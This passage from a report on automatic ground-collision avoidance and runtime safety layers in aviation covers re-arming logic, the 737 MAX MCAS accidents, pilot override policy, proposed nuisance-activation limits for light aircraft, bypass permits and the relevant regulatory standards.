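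Engineers can also have the layer re-arm when the reason for inhibiting it ends, for instance when a fighter climbs away from a target range. This suits a pilot's work better than re-arming after a fixed time, but the layer must check that a recovery is still possible and warn the pilot before it becomes active. Otherwise it could begin a fly-up as soon as it comes back on, which would give the pilot a reason to switch it off again.

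The end of a recovery presents a similar problem. LeClair and colleagues warn that levelling the aircraft as soon as it clears a hillside could point it back at higher ground and trigger a second activation. They recommend that light aircraft keep climbing on the final heading until the pilot takes over. The F-16 and F-35 instead return control at once, which suits a pilot who wants to continue a low-level mission.

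### Overrides and the lesson of the 737 MAX

Automatic re-arming can also cause deaths. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a system called MCAS pushed the nose down when the one sensor it was using showed too high an angle between the wing and the airflow. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings repeatedly triggered it on two airliners soon after take-off, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle acceptably at high angles of attack, so it wasn't strictly a runtime safety layer. But it took control in response to a hazard that didn't exist. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but it could act again five seconds after they released the switches. They could also cut the power to the trim motor, if they recognised the problem in time. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the first crew had never read about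 it. The second crew cut the power but couldn't move the trim by hand at high speed, so they restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The crews in the MCAS accidents had ways to stop the system, but these were hard to find and use under pressure, and MCAS kept re-arming on the same bad data. The case therefore supports a more specific conclusion than the one often drawn from it, that pilots must be able to defeat any automatic system. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once for each event and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column.

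IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, holds that pilots must always be able to override or disengage automatic safety systems instantly and keep ultimate authority over the aircraft. The strongest argument against this comes from the accidents that Auto-GCAS exists to prevent. The FAA VAIL Project's *Airplane Certification and its Effects on Digital Safety System Design* argues that asking a pilot to approve a recovery makes little sense because whatever caused the danger is probably still affecting the pilot. It adds that this is awkward for regulators, since aviation law makes the pilot in command responsible for safety.

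The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a layer can act without asking first and still let the pilot cancel it immediately. An unconscious pilot, who needs the layer most, can't cancel it and so remains protected. The Learjet crews in Gahan's tests, who had seen the system work, strongly agreed that the ability to cancel was a requirement and not just a desirable feature.

Nobody knows how often disoriented pilots would cancel a recovery they needed. But for light aircraft, an override seems worth the risk under the limits that LeClair and colleagues propose. Those limits would allow up to one erroneous activation that creates a danger of collision per 100,000 hours of en-route flight. By the earlier estimate, a ground-collision system could prevent at most about one fatal accident per 390,000 hours. If a system barely met the limit, and every dangerous activation led to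 a fatal crash unless the pilot stopped it, pilots would have to stop about three-quarters of them for the system to prevent as many fatal accidents as it caused.

The numbers are different for fighters because their pilots face a much higher risk of hitting the ground, but Auto-GCAS has saved pilots even though they can override it.

What a safety layer does after an override matters as much as the override itself. Suppose that 1 percent of activations come from a fault, and that pilots cancel 95 percent of those and 2 percent of the needed ones. A single cancellation then raises the chance that the layer is faulty from 1 percent to about 32 percent. The layer should therefore check its data against an independent sensor before it activates again, which MCAS did not do. It should not switch itself off, because with these invented figures a cancelled activation is still more likely than not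 to have been needed.

LeClair and colleagues propose two further protections. The layer should send its commands through a separate autopilot that moves the controls only at normal rates, so a faulty command can't produce a violent movement and the pilot can overpower it. If the pilot cancels a recovery, the visual warning should stay on while the terrain remains a threat, so that a disoriented pilot has a reason to reconsider. These measures make an override safer, but there are no data on whether they make pilots more willing to leave the layer on.

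### Recording trips and approving bypasses

Records of the switch's position would show how often pilots turn Auto-GCAS off. If they also covered mode changes and cancellations, engineers could see which manoeuvres lead pilots to use the switch and adjust the layer for those manoeuvres. In the three-year study of F-16 pilots, trust stayed high when a known nuisance was awaiting a fix, so acting on such records may do more to keep the layer on than collecting them.

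If commanders use records to punish pilots, crews may look for ways to weaken the safety layer that leave no record, such as putting paper over an alarm speaker, as someone did at the Washington control centre. A squadron could reduce this risk by letting safety staff analyse the data without passing names to commanders.

Process plants provide a model for longer bypasses. A permit records the reason, who approved the bypass, when it ends and what will protect the plant in the meantime. A squadron could do the same for strafing practice by allowing pilots to switch Auto-GCAS off on one range for one week, with a higher minimum pull-out height and an observer who calls out aircraft that are too low. After a week, someone would have to apply again and give a reason. With weekly renewal, officials at Guam would have had to reconsider the inhibit dozens of times before the crash.

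Replacing the lost protection is the hardest part. An observer can warn a distracted pilot but can't help one who has passed out, so a permit shouldn't cover manoeuvres with a high risk of losing consciousness. Approval also has to be quick, because if it takes two days and the mission is tonight, a crew may switch the system off without asking. Time limits and substitute measures are standard practice in plants, but the plant sources described earlier give no figures for how much they reduce bypassing.

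### Proposed nuisance limits for light aircraft

Regulators can act earlier by making a low nuisance rate a condition of approval. LeClair and colleagues argue in a 2024 proposal, which isn't official FAA policy, that automatic systems need lower nuisance rates than existing terrain warnings if pilots are to use them.

Like the FAA's guidance on cockpit alerts, the proposal separates nuisance activations from erroneous ones, which are caused by a fault such as a bad terrain map. It sets limits for both. The last column gives the number of flight hours without such an event needed to show, at 95 percent confidence, that a system meets the limit.

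| Event | Severity | Proposed limit | Event-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance activation in cruise, at least 1,000 feet above mountains | Minor | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 |
| Nuisance activation in continuous flight at the minimum clearance over mountains | Minor | 1 in 10 hours | 30 |
| Erroneous activation that creates a collision risk, en route | Hazardous | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 |
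| Erroneous activation that creates a collision risk, near airports | Hazardous | 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 |

The team's 61.3 hours of test flying were too few to show that a system meets the cruise limit. Even with no nuisance activations, that much flying would have ruled out only rates above about one every 20 hours. LeClair and colleagues accept that flight tests can't establish the rates of rarer failures and call for large numbers of computer simulations instead.

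Simulation works less well for nuisance activations because engineers first need to know how pilots really fly, which they can learn from recorded traffic. Hook and colleagues replayed 3,377 hours of it. That is enough in principle to test a cruise limit of one nuisance activation per 1,000 hours, but most of the activations came near airports, where that limit doesn't apply. A regulator would need a similar collection of recorded flights over mountains.

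Under the proposal, the system also should not interfere with an aircraft that stays at least 500 feet above the ground in cruise, or 250 feet during take-off and landing. When the system does intervene, the aircraft should clear the terrain by at least 200 feet in cruise and 100 feet near an airport. A system that met these figures would not have activated during much of the legal low flying that set off alerts in Alaska.

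A single nuisance activation can reasonably be called "minor", since the pilot can fly on, but that label understates the harm if repeated nuisances lead the pilot to switch the system off before a real emergency. The separate limit on the nuisance rate partly addresses this, but nobody has tested whether one activation in 1,000 hours, or one in 10, is rare enough to keep pilots from switching the system off.

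Existing autopilot rules could also require pilots to switch off the protection when they need it most. For example, the manual for one Garmin autopilot in the Piper Cherokee, a small private aircraft, requires pilots to disengage it below 200 feet on an approach and below 800 feet in all other flight. A ground-collision avoidance system that works through that autopilot would have to stop working just as the ground became a threat. LeClair and colleagues propose an exception for emergency recoveries, which manufacturers could add to the manual after showing that it is safe.

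### What existing standards require

European rules for large aircraft cover nuisance alerts, but not automatic recoveries. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, requires manufacturers to design cockpit alerting systems that minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts and prevent inappropriate or unnecessary ones. Its safeguards on silencing a faulty alert are much like the FAA's.

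In its accompanying guidance, EASA warns that needless alerts add to workload and cause a cry-wolf effect. It also asks manufacturers to document analyses and tests showing that any delayed or inhibited alerts don't harm safety. The same requirement would be useful for automatic suppression zones, such as the rectangles around runways in NASA's system.

But the rule text sets no maximum nuisance rate, so two manufacturers could both claim to have minimised nuisance alerts with very different results, and a regulator would have to judge each design individually. A numerical limit like those in the light-aircraft proposal is easier to enforce, although a system could meet a poorly chosen limit and still be one that pilots won't tolerate.

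ASTM International's F3269 standard covers runtime assurance. NASA designed the software behind its light-aircraft system to follow the standard's approach, but the system still had a high activation rate in the recorded traffic. A sound architecture helps engineers show that the safety layer will take over when it should, but they still have to tune the point at which it takes over.

Some ways of reducing nuisance activations, such as extra escape paths, selectable modes and re-arming logic, make the layer harder to certify because they add conditions to test. The FAA VAIL Project notes that the work of checking a system grows steeply with its complexity, and recommends that each safety system deal with only one kind of hazard. Separate systems also let a pilot who finds the ground-collision layer a nuisance switch it off without losing protection against other aircraft.

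### The US response to inhibited terrain warnings

After the Ketchikan and Togiak crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board asked for changes that would reduce the need to inhibit terrain warnings. According to LeClair and colleagues, a committee of RTCA, which develops US aviation standards, listed sixteen options in 2020, including a certified warning system based on NASA's ground-collision software.

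The committee settled on a less demanding option, a tool that uses the NASA software to make pilots more aware of nearby terrain. According to RTCA, the committee chose this tool because developers could produce it fairly quickly, it raised no regulatory issues, and its use would be voluntary.

Those advantages matter because a certified replacement could take years, and pilots would go on flying with their warnings inhibited in the meantime. But a voluntary tool doesn't change the thresholds in the equipment that pilots were switching off, and operators with the weakest safety culture are probably the least likely to adopt it. Pilots who do adopt it might feel safer inhibiting the certified warning. The FAA could check for this by comparing how often aircraft with and without the tool fly with their warnings inhibited, but neither RTCA's account nor LeClair and colleagues' report gives those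 figures.
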